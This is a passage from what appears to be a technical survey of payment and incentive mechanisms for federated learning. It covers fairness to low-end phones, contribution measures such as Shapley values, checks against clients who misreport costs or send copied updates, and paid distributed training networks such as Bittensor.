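The contracts of Tan and colleagues define effort as the number of examples multiplied by the number of training passes. This is reasonable when every device trains the same model. If there were two model sizes, devices would earn the same for training either one on the same examples, so those that could train the larger model would choose the smaller one.

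Paying clients by contribution requires a score for how much each one improves the model, and differences in model size can distort that score. Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora tested whether clients whose updates differ more from the average have more unusual data. The difference mostly reflected model width, with narrower models differing more (correlations of −0.72 to −0.84). After they accounted for width, the difference gave little or no sign of which clients had unusual data. A server that paid for unusual updates would therefore reward owners of high-memory devices for understating their memory, since they would do less work and appear to have rarer data.

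*Resource Allocation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Computing Capability* (2025) proposes a way to correct for a related problem, in which slower clients complete fewer training passes. The method groups clients by computing power, then gives extra weight to slow groups with high scores and less weight to fast groups with low scores. The server uses these weights to combine the clients' updates, not to set payments.

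### Few incentive schemes include memory

Incentive schemes that treat memory as a separate cost or limit are very hard to find. Jiao and colleagues assume in their auction that every device has enough memory. Iqbal points out that most schemes assume all clients train the same kind of model, while research on memory-saving training often leaves out payment. *Memory-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Layer Pruning* (2025), for example, simulates devices with 3 to 9 GB of available memory and excludes those with too little for the job. *Optimizations on resource constrained federated learning with diverse clients* (Liu, 2024) studies rewards and models adapted to each client as separate problems.

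Research on split learning has come closest to setting each client's work and reward together. *How Can Incentives and Cut Layer Selection Influence Data Contribution* (Lee, Poor and colleagues, 2024) describes a Stackelberg game in which the server chooses both the reward and the layer at which to split the model. Clients then decide how much data to contribute based on their expected energy use. Moving the split also changes how much memory a client needs, so a server could add a memory limit for each device. *Incentivizing Multi-Tenant Split Federated Learning for Foundation Models at the Network Edge* (2025) covers settings where several model owners fine-tune large models this way. Its method predicts how much devices will contribute from how often they take part.

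*MURIM* (2025) describes a reputation system that checks whether clients' resource reports are consistent with each other and with the clients' behaviour in training. Such a check could catch a phone that reports little memory one day and trains the full model the next, but not one that always underreports its memory.

Iqbal's scheme rewards clients with knowledge from the server's model, which each client uses to improve its own, so there is no need to set a price for memory. In the tests, clients' models became almost as accurate as the server's. This suits organisations that want a better model, but a phone owner who has no use for one would still need to be paid money.

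## Fairness in who is paid, how much, and who is left out

On the contract menu for devices A to D, D's owner receives 8 cents for one round. A's owner receives 15 cents for four rounds, or 3.75 cents each. D earns the most per round, but the round costs its owner all 8 cents, while A's owner keeps 11 cents after costs. Both owners could call this unfair, because people judge fair pay by different standards:

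- Equal pay for equal work: every client gets the same amount per round.
- Pay in proportion to contribution: a client's share of the money matches its share of the improvement in the model.
- Pay that covers cost: no client loses by joining.
- Equal surplus: every client has the same amount left after costs.
- An equal chance to take part: every willing client is equally likely to get work.

The next table shows the payments these standards would require, in cents. In every row but the last, device A does four rounds, B three, C two and D one, as on the menu. The table omits pay by contribution because it depends on how the server measures contribution.

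| Scheme | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract menu | 15 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Equal pay per round, at a rate D accepts | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 80 |
| Exact cost | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| Equal surplus, same total as the menu | 9.75 | 11.75 | 13.75 | 13.75 | 49 |
| Equal share of the work, 2.5 rounds each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

Equal pay per round costs the server 31 cents more than the menu, and none of the extra money goes to D. If the server spread the menu's 49 cents evenly over the ten rounds, it would pay 4.9 cents per round and D's owner would refuse. Sharing the work equally raises the clients' real costs from 26 cents to 37.5 cents, because D does more of the work and A does less.

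Exact cost and equal surplus work only if the server knows what each device's work costs. In the equal-surplus row, A's owner could take D's job, receive 13.75 cents for a round that costs 1 cent, and keep 12.75 cents instead of 5.75. When the server can't see costs, a low-cost device always ends up with a larger surplus than a higher-cost one that does any work. Procaccia and colleagues prove that paying participants exactly their costs is truthful, but in their proof participants report what kind of data they hold, not what their work costs.

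### Measuring contribution with the Shapley value

The best-known measure of a client's contribution is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. The server calculates it by averaging how much the client adds to the model's value on joining, over every order in which the clients could join.

Suppose A and B hold similar data and D holds messages in a rare dialect. A model trained by A or B alone is worth 12 cents a round to the server, and one trained by both is worth 15. D has too few messages to train a useful model alone, but adding D to A, B or both raises the value by 9 cents, so a model trained by all three is worth 24 cents.

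| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| A, D, B | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| B, A, D | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| B, D, A | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| D, A, B | 21 | 3 | 0 |
| D, B, A | 3 | 21 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 9 | 9 | 6 |

The three values add up to 24 cents, so the method divides the model's whole value among the clients. A and B get the same amount because they contribute equally.

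But D's Shapley value is only 6 cents and its round costs 8, so its owner would leave. The server would then lose 9 cents of value, while only 8 cents of cost would be saved. The Shapley value does not depend on effort or hardship. For example, A's owner receives 9 cents for a round that costs 1 cent. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, point out that the guarantees of such rewards rest on the assumption that participants are already willing to contribute the data they have.

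A simpler measure is the value the model would lose if one client left. This gives A and B 3 cents each and D 9 cents, which covers D's cost and leaves the server with 9 cents. The measure fails when clients hold the same data. If two phones held the same dialect messages, neither would earn anything, because the model would lose nothing if only one left, even though it would lose 9 cents of value if both did.

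Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing, because the server must evaluate a model for every possible group of clients. Three clients form 7 groups, ten form 1,023 and forty form more than a trillion. Servers therefore usually estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which clients could join, and they can average saved updates instead of training each group's model from scratch. They still need each client's update separately, which rules out privacy systems that reveal only the sum of the updates.

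The choice of test data matters as much as the formula. If the server's test set contains no messages in client D's dialect, D's measured contribution will be close to zero.

### Individual prices and a single buyer

The price-discrimination game, which Zhang, Yang and Zhang (2023) describe in *Price-Discrimination Game for Distributed Resource Management in Federated Learning*, combines contribution and cost in one price for each client. The server sets a time limit for a round and pays for every second by which a client beats it:

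client's profit = price × (time limit − time taken) − cost per joule × energy used

A higher price makes it worthwhile for a client to run its processor faster. The best speed rises with the cube root of the price, so the server has to offer eight times the price to double a client's speed.

The server starts with the lowest prices at which clients would work. It then raises the price for whichever client is slowest, until a shorter round is no longer worth the extra money. It never pays a client to finish before the slowest one, because the round would not end any sooner. Finally, it removes clients one at a time for as long as this lowers its combined measure of error, time and payments.

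In a simulation of 40 clients training an image classifier, individual prices gave the server a better result than identical pricing at every round length tested when ten clients took part. Under individual prices, clients that trained on more data also made more profit, whereas identical pricing favoured those with little data.

The chosen clients' profits were more equal than under other selection methods, but this was because the server had picked clients with similar processors and connections. A scheme can make pay more equal by leaving out clients that differ from the rest. The simulation also gave all clients the same cost per joule, so it did not distinguish a phone on a charger from one with a low battery.

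Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that a server with no competitors can push clients' profits towards zero, because clients will accept any price slightly above their costs. They suggest that competition between servers would raise prices, and that clients have more bargaining power when others cannot supply the same data. D's owner might therefore do well in such a market, while owners of ordinary phones with ordinary data would earn very little.

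### Should weak devices earn more per round?

The simplest reason to pay D's owner more is that the work costs them more. If they were paid less than 8 cents, they would be subsidising the model. Higher pay also brings in data that the other phones may not have.

Critics can object that this subsidises inefficiency, since A could do eight rounds for the cost of one from D. Hiring only A makes sense if all rounds are equally useful, but often they are not. Procaccia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten characters from two participants, keeping the total number of examples fixed. As one participant's share of the examples grew, the error on that participant's own data fell.

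A version of their two-person example shows when D is worth its price. Suppose a round uses one message, and nearly all of D's messages are in the dialect but only 2% of A's are. A would need 50 rounds on average to supply one dialect message, which would cost 50 cents. D can supply one for about 8 cents, or about 20 cents including the extra rent the other devices receive because D is on the menu. If 20% of A's messages were in the dialect, A could supply one for 5 cents, and hiring D for its dialect would be wasteful.

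Higher pay for expensive devices also gives every owner a reason to claim to have one. The contract menu prevents this, but only by leaving A's owner a large surplus.

Some high costs are also avoidable. If D's owner has Wi-Fi at home, the server could wait until D connects to it instead of paying for mobile data. But waiting can introduce its own bias. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), if phones train only when plugged in, the mix of people whose phones are training at any hour may depend on who works day shifts and who works night shifts. Collecting updates over at least a full day should reduce this bias.

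### What happens to the people left out

Paying more for coverage makes sense only if owners of cheap or slow phones have different data from other owners. Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*. They used a mobile operator's records of 53,253 phones moving between base stations in a European capital over 14 days, and sorted the 178 phone models into three classes by age, price and processor speed.

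Owners of low-class phones visited fewer places and stayed within a smaller area. The ranking of phone models by capability correlated with their ranking by owners' movement at 0.76 to 0.77. Low-class phones were also slightly more common in deprived neighbourhoods. They recorded less data, averaging 99 points per trajectory compared with 155 for high-class phones. Federated averaging would therefore favour high-class phones even if every phone took part.

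The researchers then trained a model to predict each phone's next location. They divided the phones among three simulated organisations and varied the mix of device classes. Their fairness measure is based on the share of the variation in prediction errors that device class explains. A 16% loss of fairness means that device class explained 16% more of the variation.

| Phones used in training | Combining method | Mean error | Median error | Change in fairness |
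|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | Federated averaging | 737 m | 308 m | Baseline |
| No low-class phones | Federated averaging | 738 m | 314 m | −16.2% |
| Equal thirds | Federated averaging | 731 m | 313 m | +34.5% |
| One class per organisation | Federated averaging | 753 m | 338 m | −37.0% |
| Natural mix | FedProx | 730 m | 299 m | +21.5% |
| Equal thirds | FedProx | 726 m | 313 m | +19.9% |

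Leaving out the low-class phones barely changed the mean error, so the overall average alone would not have revealed the harm. Equal thirds gave the fairest result with almost no loss of accuracy, but the difference between high-class and low-class phones remained statistically clear. FedProx, which penalizes local models for moving too far from the shared one, achieved part of the gain without any information about phone models.

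These results come from one wealthy city, and the training ran on the researchers' own processors instead of on phones. They show that the mix of devices affects who gets accurate predictions, but they don't show whether payments would produce a better mix.

Recommendation systems may have the same problem. *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning* (2022) points out that earlier work on federated learning treated differences in devices and data as independent. Zanella and colleagues cite its evidence that leaving out low-class devices can make a recommendation model significantly less fair.

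Some of the differences between photographs come from the devices that took them. When Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from one type of phone and tested it on another, accuracy fell by 19.4% on average and by up to 50.7%. When they trained on a mix of phones that matched market shares, accuracy was lowest on the Galaxy S22, even though it was an expensive phone and the third most common in the mix.

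They also found a partial remedy that needs no payments. If the shared model already fits a client's photos well, the client randomly varies the photos' colour balance and brightness during training. Combined with a method of averaging the model's parameters, this cut the variance in accuracy between phone types by 79.5% and raised the lowest accuracy from 61.2% to 64.7%. On photos from real users with more than 1,000 types of device, however, the variance fell by only 6.3%.

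Many phones miss training because they don't meet the conditions for it at the right time, rather than because their hardware is weak. *Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data* (2020) found that more than 30% of devices had not taken part by the time the model reached its target accuracy, mainly for this reason. An organiser may therefore reach many more people by relaxing the conditions, or by paying owners for the inconvenience of training on battery power.

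Slow phones and connections matter for fairness because they are more common among poorer people. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) argues that methods which make better use of late updates could improve coverage of poorer and less-connected populations.

### Rewarding clients with better or worse models

Where clients want the finished model, the organiser can use it as the reward. Giving everyone the same model sounds fair but invites free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with a simple formula for accuracy:

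accuracy = a − 2√(k/m)

Here m is the total number of examples, a is the best possible accuracy and k is the difficulty of the task. One more example raises accuracy by about √k/m^1.5. A client working alone stops collecting when this gain is worth no more than c, its cost per example. It then has k^(1/3)/c^(2/3) examples, so a client with eight times the cost collects a quarter as many.

Suppose four clients have per-example costs in the ratio 1:2:4:8 and all receive the same model. The client with the lowest cost collects examples until one more is worth only what it costs to collect. At that point, another example is worth less than it would cost any of the other three, so they contribute nothing and the group produces no more data than the lowest-cost client would have produced alone.

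The paper's remedy is accuracy shaping, which involves no payments and gives less accurate models to clients that contribute less. The server can weaken a model by adding noise or by training it on only part of the data. Each extra example must improve a client's model enough to be worth collecting, and every client must get a model at least as accurate as one it could train alone on the same data.

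*Paid with Models*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, analyzes what happens when clients' costs are private. If the server knew the costs, it would do best to give every client the best model and ask low-cost clients for more data. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the server would gain nothing by withholding it. When costs are hidden, a low-cost client could claim to have high costs so that it can contribute less. To prevent this, the server may have to give high-cost clients a worse model.

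The type with the lowest data cost then always gets the best model, and the type with the highest does no better than it would on its own. In one simulation, the highest-cost type's data cost 0.5 per unit, 500 times as much as the lowest-cost type's. It contributed 104.3 units at a total cost of 52.15 and received a model worth 52.2, so it gained almost nothing. The paper nevertheless presents this result as a benefit of collaboration for small participants.

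In simulations with two types of client, the best contract became more likely to offer everyone the same terms as the share of clients with a higher burden per unit of data rose. These clients then get as good a model as the others but must contribute as much data, so they still gain nothing over working alone. The other clients gain because contributing the same data is less of a burden for them.

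Accuracy shaping suits companies that can decide how much to invest in data, but it is much harder on people whose phones limit what they can contribute. D's owner would be disadvantaged twice, because the shared model was trained on little of the dialect and D would receive a weakened copy of that model. An organiser that pays money can instead give everyone the full model and use the payments as the incentive.

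### Keeping clients willing to stay

Even a full-quality model can drive clients away if it works badly on their data. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, study organisations that stop sending updates whenever the shared model is less accurate on their own test data than the model they already have. Their system, FedUCA, tries to keep these organisations by changing how much each update counts:

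1. The server tells each client what weight its last update had in the average.
2. The client removes its own update from the shared model, then tests how accurate the model would be with its update at various weights.
3. It fits a curve to the results and sends the server the curve's three parameters, along with the lowest accuracy it will accept.
4. The server looks for weights that bring every client above its minimum, or as close as possible.

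The server creates a safety margin by planning with several sets of weights and then using their average. Suppose a client would get 60% accuracy with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, but 64% with a weight of 0.2. If the server plans for equal chances of 0.1 and 0.3, the plan assumes 60% accuracy, but the average weight of 0.2 gives the client 64%.

In tests on three image datasets, 51% to 54% of clients took part under FedUCA. Under federated averaging, fewer than 12% did, because a poor first model drove clients away and their absence made the next model worse. On CIFAR-10, with the more uneven of two data splits, FedUCA reached 66.9% accuracy and federated averaging reached 16.6%. When all clients had to take part in the first five rounds, which made the comparison fairer, federated averaging reached 47.7%.

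Most of the accuracy gain came from choosing the weights well. With a single set of weights, FedUCA still reached 63.8% accuracy, although only 29% of clients took part. The safety margin mainly helped keep more clients involved.

Yashwanth and colleagues designed FedUCA for organisations, and its clients make decisions without considering the computing, bandwidth or power they would use. They also assume that clients report truthfully, although a client might gain influence by overstating the accuracy it needs. A higher weight could make the model more useful to the owner of a phone like D, but it would not pay for the mobile data.

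Another approach is to build fairness into the rule that assigns work. Gao, Ren and Yu (2024), in *Fairness-Aware Multi-Server Federated Learning Task Delegation over Wireless Networks*, keep a running total of each server's past access to training tasks. The system minimises average cost while preventing any total from growing without limit. It also offers contracts to clients whose costs are private. Compared with the best existing method, it cut costs by 27.34% but improved fairness by only 0.63%. This fairness is between servers competing for tasks, but an organiser could keep similar totals for clients.

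### Remedies and what they cost

A participation floor guarantees a client or group a minimum share of the rounds. Suppose the server needs one update per round and wants D to supply at least one in five. D earns 0.2 credits every round and spends 1 credit when it takes part. When the server compares D with A, it subtracts 10 cents from D's cost for each credit D holds.

| Round | D's credit | D's cost minus credit (cents) | A's cost (cents) | Device chosen |
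|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | D |

After round 5, D's credit returns to zero and the cycle starts again. The five rounds cost 12 cents instead of 5, so the floor adds an average of 1.4 cents a round. Direct tests of such floors in federated learning are hard to find.

A floor can also raise the payment to D's owner. If the server pays critical payments, the owner could bid up to 9 cents in round 5 and still win. If the owner deliberately lost that round, the critical payment would rise to 11 cents in round 6. The server should therefore fix the payment for these guaranteed rounds in advance.

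Reimbursing clients' costs and adding a bonus for their contribution ensures that useful clients can afford to stay. In the Shapley example, A, B and D together cost 11 cents a round and the model is worth 24 cents. The server could repay those costs and divide a bonus of 8 cents in proportion to the Shapley values. A would receive 1 + 3 = 4 cents, B 2 + 3 = 5 and D 8 + 2 = 10. These payments total 19 cents, so the server keeps 5 cents and every owner receives more than their costs.

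Under this scheme, an owner who overstates a cost by 1 cent receives 1 cent more. The server can avoid relying on individual claims by paying published rates, such as a typical local price for each megabyte transferred and a fixed allowance for training on battery. Owners with unusually expensive data plans would still lose money and might leave.

Quotas by device class are the remedy closest to the equal thirds that Zanella and colleagues tested. Suppose a server needs 40 updates a round from 100 clients, 25 with each of the four devices. The cheapest choice is 25 A clients and 15 B clients, at a real cost of 55 cents. Taking ten of each type would cost 150 cents. A smaller quota of five D clients, replacing five of the B clients, would add 5 × (8 − 2) = 30 cents to the 55.

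These figures are real costs, and the server will pay more if devices with low costs can pass as devices with high costs. If the server cannot check the classes at all, it would have to pay all 40 clients 8 cents each, 320 cents in total. Where quotas are too expensive, the server can try FedProx or give more weight to updates from clients that seldom take part, as Luo and colleagues do, though this weighting makes training more erratic.

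An organiser should base quotas on the population the model will serve. High-class phones made up 48.5% of the phones that Zanella and colleagues studied in the capital, but only 16.2% of those in the operator's national records from two years earlier. Phones also move down the ranking as they age, so the researchers recommend updating the classes periodically.

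## Detecting false claims and testing a scheme before use

Quotas by device class work only if the server can tell the classes apart. Most other schemes also depend on something clients report about themselves. The table lists common ways to cheat and a check for each.

| Trick | What the server may notice | Check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating costs | Bids well above those of similar phones | Critical payments, or published rates for data and battery use | Critical payments need competing bidders, and published rates ignore unusual costs |
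| Claiming a faster processor | Updates arrive later than the claimed speed implies | A timed test task | Phones slow down as they heat up |
| False battery or charging reports | A phone with a "full" battery keeps dropping out | Readings signed by the phone's hardware | Many old phones can't provide them |
| Less training than promised | An update arrives early or barely improves the model | Scoring on held-out examples | Honest clients with unusual data score badly |
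| Copied or empty updates | An update closely matches another one or the current model | Comparing updates | A little random noise can disguise a copy |
| One device posing as many | Several accounts share a connection and send similar updates | A deposit or a hardware check for each account | Deposits deter poorer owners |
| Collusion among bidders | Losing bids rise together | A maximum price set before bidding | The server must estimate costs |

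In a timed test, the server measures how long the phone takes to do a small piece of training. The test should last several minutes, because the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues measured lost about half its speed as it warmed up. Even then, an owner could pass the job to a faster computer.

Hardware attestation makes it harder for clients to make false claims. A chip in the phone signs a statement that the phone is genuine and runs unmodified software, using a key that the owner can't read. The statement can also tie each account to one physical phone. But it doesn't show that the training data are real, and somebody with forty cheap phones could still open forty accounts.

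Held-out scoring measures how much an update reduces the model's error on examples the server has kept back. As with Shapley values, these examples must include rare kinds of data such as D's dialect.

Checking every update closely may cost too much, so the server can check a random sample and penalise clients it catches cheating. Suppose a client saves 4 cents a round by skipping the training, and the server checks 5% of updates. To cancel the expected gain from cheating, the penalty, including any payment the server withholds, must be at least 4/0.05 = 80 cents. A client that cheats in fifty rounds has an 8% chance of escaping every check.

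If the check wrongly fails one honest update in a hundred, honest owners lose an average of 0.04 cents a round. But an owner whose update is wrongly failed loses 80 cents at once, which is what D's owner spends on ten rounds. The server should therefore repeat a failed check before imposing a penalty. It can also hold back part of a client's earnings until the project ends, which is easier on poor owners than requiring a deposit in advance.

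### Privacy limits what the server can check

Many of these checks require the server to see each client's update, which can reveal information about the client's data. Secure aggregation prevents this by showing the server only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. If phone A's update is 3, phone B's is 5 and their secret number is 20, A sends 23 and B sends −15. The server can add these to get 8, but it can't recover either update.

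Secure aggregation prevents the server from paying clients by contribution. To measure what a client added, the server would have to compare the model with and without that client's update. If it knew both the total of all updates and the total without that client's, it could subtract one from the other and recover the update that secure aggregation is meant to hide. The server also can't score a single update on held-out examples or compare two updates to find copies.

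The server can still pay a fixed amount for each upload or score clients in groups. Group scoring gives weak incentives, because a client that shares a bonus with 99 others gets only a hundredth of what its effort adds to the bonus. The server can also score updates inside trusted execution environments, the sealed hardware that Google now uses for training, and release only the payments.

Battery and location reports also reveal personal information. If a phone charges from 11 each night until 7, its owner probably sleeps during those hours. A change in that pattern could reveal a night shift, a trip or a new partner. Wi-Fi and base-station records can show where somebody lives and works, and the phone model can suggest their income.

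The server rarely needs details of a phone's battery, connection and charging status. The phone can check these itself and report only whether it is ready to train. If it also sends only its calculated cost, as suggested earlier, the server has less information for catching a false claim.

### A deposit auction

Tan and colleagues designed their deposit auction, LCSFLA, for vehicles that might leave before uploading their work. A round has five steps:

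1. Each vehicle reports the energy it needs for one pass of training and the quality of its radio link. The first time, it also reports how many examples it has in each category.
2. The server calculates the value of each vehicle's data, giving more weight to categories that have had little training.
3. It chooses the winners, their number of training passes and their bandwidth to get the greatest total value after energy costs.
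4. Each winner pays a deposit.
5. The winners train and upload their updates, and the server pays each one a preset reward.

As explained earlier, the deposit is the preset reward minus the client's Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment. Written out in full, it is:

preset reward − client's own value − other winners' net benefit + greatest net benefit without this client

In the earlier auction for two updates, the server valued the updates from A, B and C at 10, 9 and 9 cents, and the clients' costs were 1, 2 and 4 cents. It chose A and B. With a preset reward of 20 cents, A's deposit is 20 − 10 − 7 + 12 = 15 cents and B's is 20 − 9 − 9 + 14 = 16 cents. If they finish, A receives 5 cents more than it deposited and B receives 4 cents more.

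Once A has paid its deposit, it gains 20 cents by finishing, so it will continue unless the remaining work costs more than that. If the server took no deposit and paid 5 cents on completion, A would stop when the remaining work cost more than 5 cents. The preset reward must be higher than any winner's VCG payment. If the reward were 3 cents, A's deposit would be −2 cents, and the server would be paying A before A did any work.

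The deposit discourages quitting but doesn't prevent false claims about data. If A's owner exaggerated its data enough to raise its value from 10 to 13 cents, A's deposit would fall to 12 cents and it would receive 8 cents overall instead of 5. A could then upload an ordinary update and collect the full reward.

Under Tan and colleagues' formula, a client can often raise its value by claiming somewhat more examples in every category. Tan and colleagues argue that clients can't work out which lies would benefit them, because they don't know what data the others hold or which categories the server needs. But a client doesn't need to know either to inflate every category, so the server would need another check on the data, such as held-out scoring.

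In simulations with 100 clients and ten winners a round, LCSFLA reached 56.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under one of two uneven data splits, compared with 54.5% for random selection. The simulated clients neither lied nor quit, so the experiments tested the choice of data but not the deposit.

### A reputation scheme

*MURIM* describes a scheme that checks over many rounds whether a client's speed matches its claims and whether the client adds an acceptable amount of privacy noise. Privacy noise is random changes to an update that make it harder to infer anything about individual examples, but too much of it makes the update less useful.

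For the speed check, the server calculates:

expected time = amount of work / claimed speed + fixed overhead

The phone in the earlier cost example needs 17 seconds to compute at 2.91 GHz and 10 to upload, 27 in total. If it claimed twice that speed, its update would be due in about 19 seconds. When the update took 27, the server would infer that the phone was only half as fast as claimed.

A client gets 1 point if its inferred speed is close to its claim, 0.5 if it is slightly further away and 0 otherwise. The server can't observe the noise directly, so it checks whether the client's contribution score is unusually high or low and gives points in the same way. It multiplies the two results to get the client's reliability score for the round, then combines these scores over time.

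The reward has three parts:

reward = a × contribution + b / time taken + c × reliability bonus

The server chooses the weights a, b and c. The bonus rises steeply once reliability passes a set level. An unreliable client can still earn the first two parts, so the server also removes clients whose reliability falls below a threshold.

In tests with 90 honest clients and ten liars, the system caught every liar and removed no honest clients when all of them had similar data. The choice of threshold mattered much more when their data differed:

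| Uneven data | Threshold | Liars remaining, of 10 | Honest clients removed, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Clothing images | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Clothing images | 0.10 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Income records | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Income records | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

At the strictest setting for income records, half of the 20 clients removed were honest.

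Phones with unstable connections would probably have more errors of this kind, because the formula assumes a fixed overhead. If a weak signal lengthened the example phone's upload from 10 seconds to 40, the server would count the extra 30 seconds as computing time and estimate the phone's speed at about 1.06 GHz, little more than a third of what the phone truthfully reported. Timing the upload separately would reduce this problem.

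The contribution score also favours ordinary data. The server multiplies each update by the square of its cosine similarity to the overall update (how closely their directions match), keeping the similarity's sign. If two updates are the same size, one with a similarity of 0.9 scores nine times as much as one with 0.3. *MURIM* gives unusual updates more weight when it combines them, but this doesn't raise their owners' contribution scores.

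*MURIM* reports up to 85% greater robustness, but its advantage over ordinary federated averaging is much smaller. When attackers reversed and enlarged their updates, accuracy fell by 0.87 percentage points under its scheme, compared with 1.29 under ordinary federated averaging and 5.92 under a version with added privacy noise. *MURIM* leaves open whether clients could defeat the checks by coordinating their false reports.

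### Charging for the model

Clients in asynchronous training can upload at different times, so a client that keeps downloading new models without contributing is harder to notice. *OPTION*, by Pan and colleagues, charges for downloads to deter this. The fee should be at least what it would cost the client to produce the improvement itself. Since clients might lie about that cost, the server estimates it from the model's gain in test accuracy.

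Suppose the download fee is 5 cents, the upload reward is 9.5 cents and a round of training costs client C 4 cents. C gains 0.5 cents if it trains and uploads an update, and loses 5 cents if it only downloads. But if the server accepts an empty update, C gains 4.5 cents without training, so the server still needs to check uploads even if it charges for downloads.

The server selects clients with probability proportional to e^(−version gap − cost), where the version gap measures how far a client's model differs from the current one. These probabilities depend heavily on the units of cost, so anyone using the formula needs to choose the scale deliberately. For the four invented devices with equal version gaps, measuring cost in cents gives A a 70% chance of selection and D 0.06%, while measuring it in dollars gives every device a chance between 24% and 26%.

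In a simulation with 80 clients, *OPTION* reached 85.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.1% for the best existing method. Pan and colleagues measured the gap between fees and the estimated costs of an update, but didn't report whether simulated free-riders lost money.

### Networks that pay strangers to train

Published accounts of schemes that pay phone owners for federated training are very hard to find. The closest large-scale evidence comes from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Several of its subnetworks train language models on public text instead of participants' private data, but they show what can happen when strangers train a model for money.

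Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a payment system called Gauntlet. It ran for 20,000 rounds to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and anybody could join. Computers called validators scored the updates:

score = model's error before the update − error after applying a small part of it

These scores varied greatly between rounds, and validators could compare only five participants at a time, so they kept a long-term ranking like those used for chess players.

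To catch copied updates, Gauntlet assigns each participant its own text. An honest update should reduce the error more on that text than on random text, while a copied update should help about equally on both. Validators also check for late uploads, wrong formats and outdated models. Each failure cuts part of the participant's score by 25%, so five failures in a row reduce that part to 24% of its original value.

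Each participant is paid in proportion to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. Participants scoring 10, 6 and 2 would earn 80%, 20% and 0% of the money. Squaring the gap encourages people to run one strong participant instead of several weak ones. If this rule were applied to phones, the lowest-scoring device would earn nothing, whatever its costs.

The finished model did about as well on three tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Nobody knows exactly how much text the participants processed, so the result doesn't show that the network used computing power as efficiently as conventional training. Lidin and colleagues also acknowledge that a harmful update could be accepted before its sender's score falls. They limit the damage by scaling updates to the same size, which suits participants with similar data.

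Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, later used Gauntlet in a much larger run, training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data centre. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B.

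Anyone could register without approval, but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 processors. These data-centre chips are expensive, so this excluded nearly everyone. Participation was also too low to keep to the training schedule, so the organisers extended it. They kept slightly more participants active in each round than they needed, to replace any that dropped out.

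*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes two problems with an earlier Bittensor subnetwork. Each participant had to fit a whole model on its own machine, and the winner took all the rewards, which encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing improvements.

IOTA divides one model's layers among participants, so people with consumer-grade processors can take part. It pays a fixed amount for each batch of work. Validators secretly choose participants, repeat part of their calculations and compare the results, so participants can't behave well only when they are being checked. But participants must follow the prescribed method exactly, whereas under Gauntlet they can earn more by improving it. Quinque and colleagues' results for IOTA are preliminary.

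Good scoring doesn't help much if other factors determine the payments. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) examined many of Bittensor's subnetworks and found that rewards depended heavily on stake, the tokens that a participant puts at risk. Among participants who did the work, the correlation between trust scores and rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30, so trust explained at most about 9% of the variation in rewards. Some validators also copied other validators' scores instead of checking the work themselves.

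The strongest checks in these networks rely on text that validators can read. In federated learning, the server can't repeat a client's training or choose its private data. It could add public examples to each job and check whether the update improves the model on them, but a dishonest client might train only on those examples.

### Common weaknesses in published tests

The experiments behind LCSFLA, MURIM and OPTION mostly use small image datasets, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Researchers usually divide the images among simulated clients and assign costs separately. Pan and colleagues draw transmission costs from a normal distribution, and Tan and colleagues draw radio link quality at random. These methods remove any connection between expensive devices and unusual data, and that connection is the main reason to recruit device D.

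Many contract schemes assume that the server knows how common each client type is. A scheme can look efficient in a simulation because the researchers used the same distribution of types to design it and to test it.

Li and colleagues used real hardware to test SWAN, their mechanism in which clients can train the model, buy it or do without it. Twenty Raspberry Pis trained over Wi-Fi, with a desktop computer as the server. In the digit test, ten devices had 50 examples each, five had 120 and five had 300. The researchers averaged the results over 30 runs.

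| Data | Setting varied | Increase in total benefit | Reduction in outside money needed for rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Cost of participation | 352.42% | 93.07% |
| Digits | Required accuracy | 100.48% | 79.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Cost of participation | 89.94% | 67.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | Required accuracy | 109.72% | 100% |

The baseline in this table is the best possible result when only clients that train can have the model. Selling copies to other clients adds buyers who benefit without training, so some of the gain comes simply from allowing sales.

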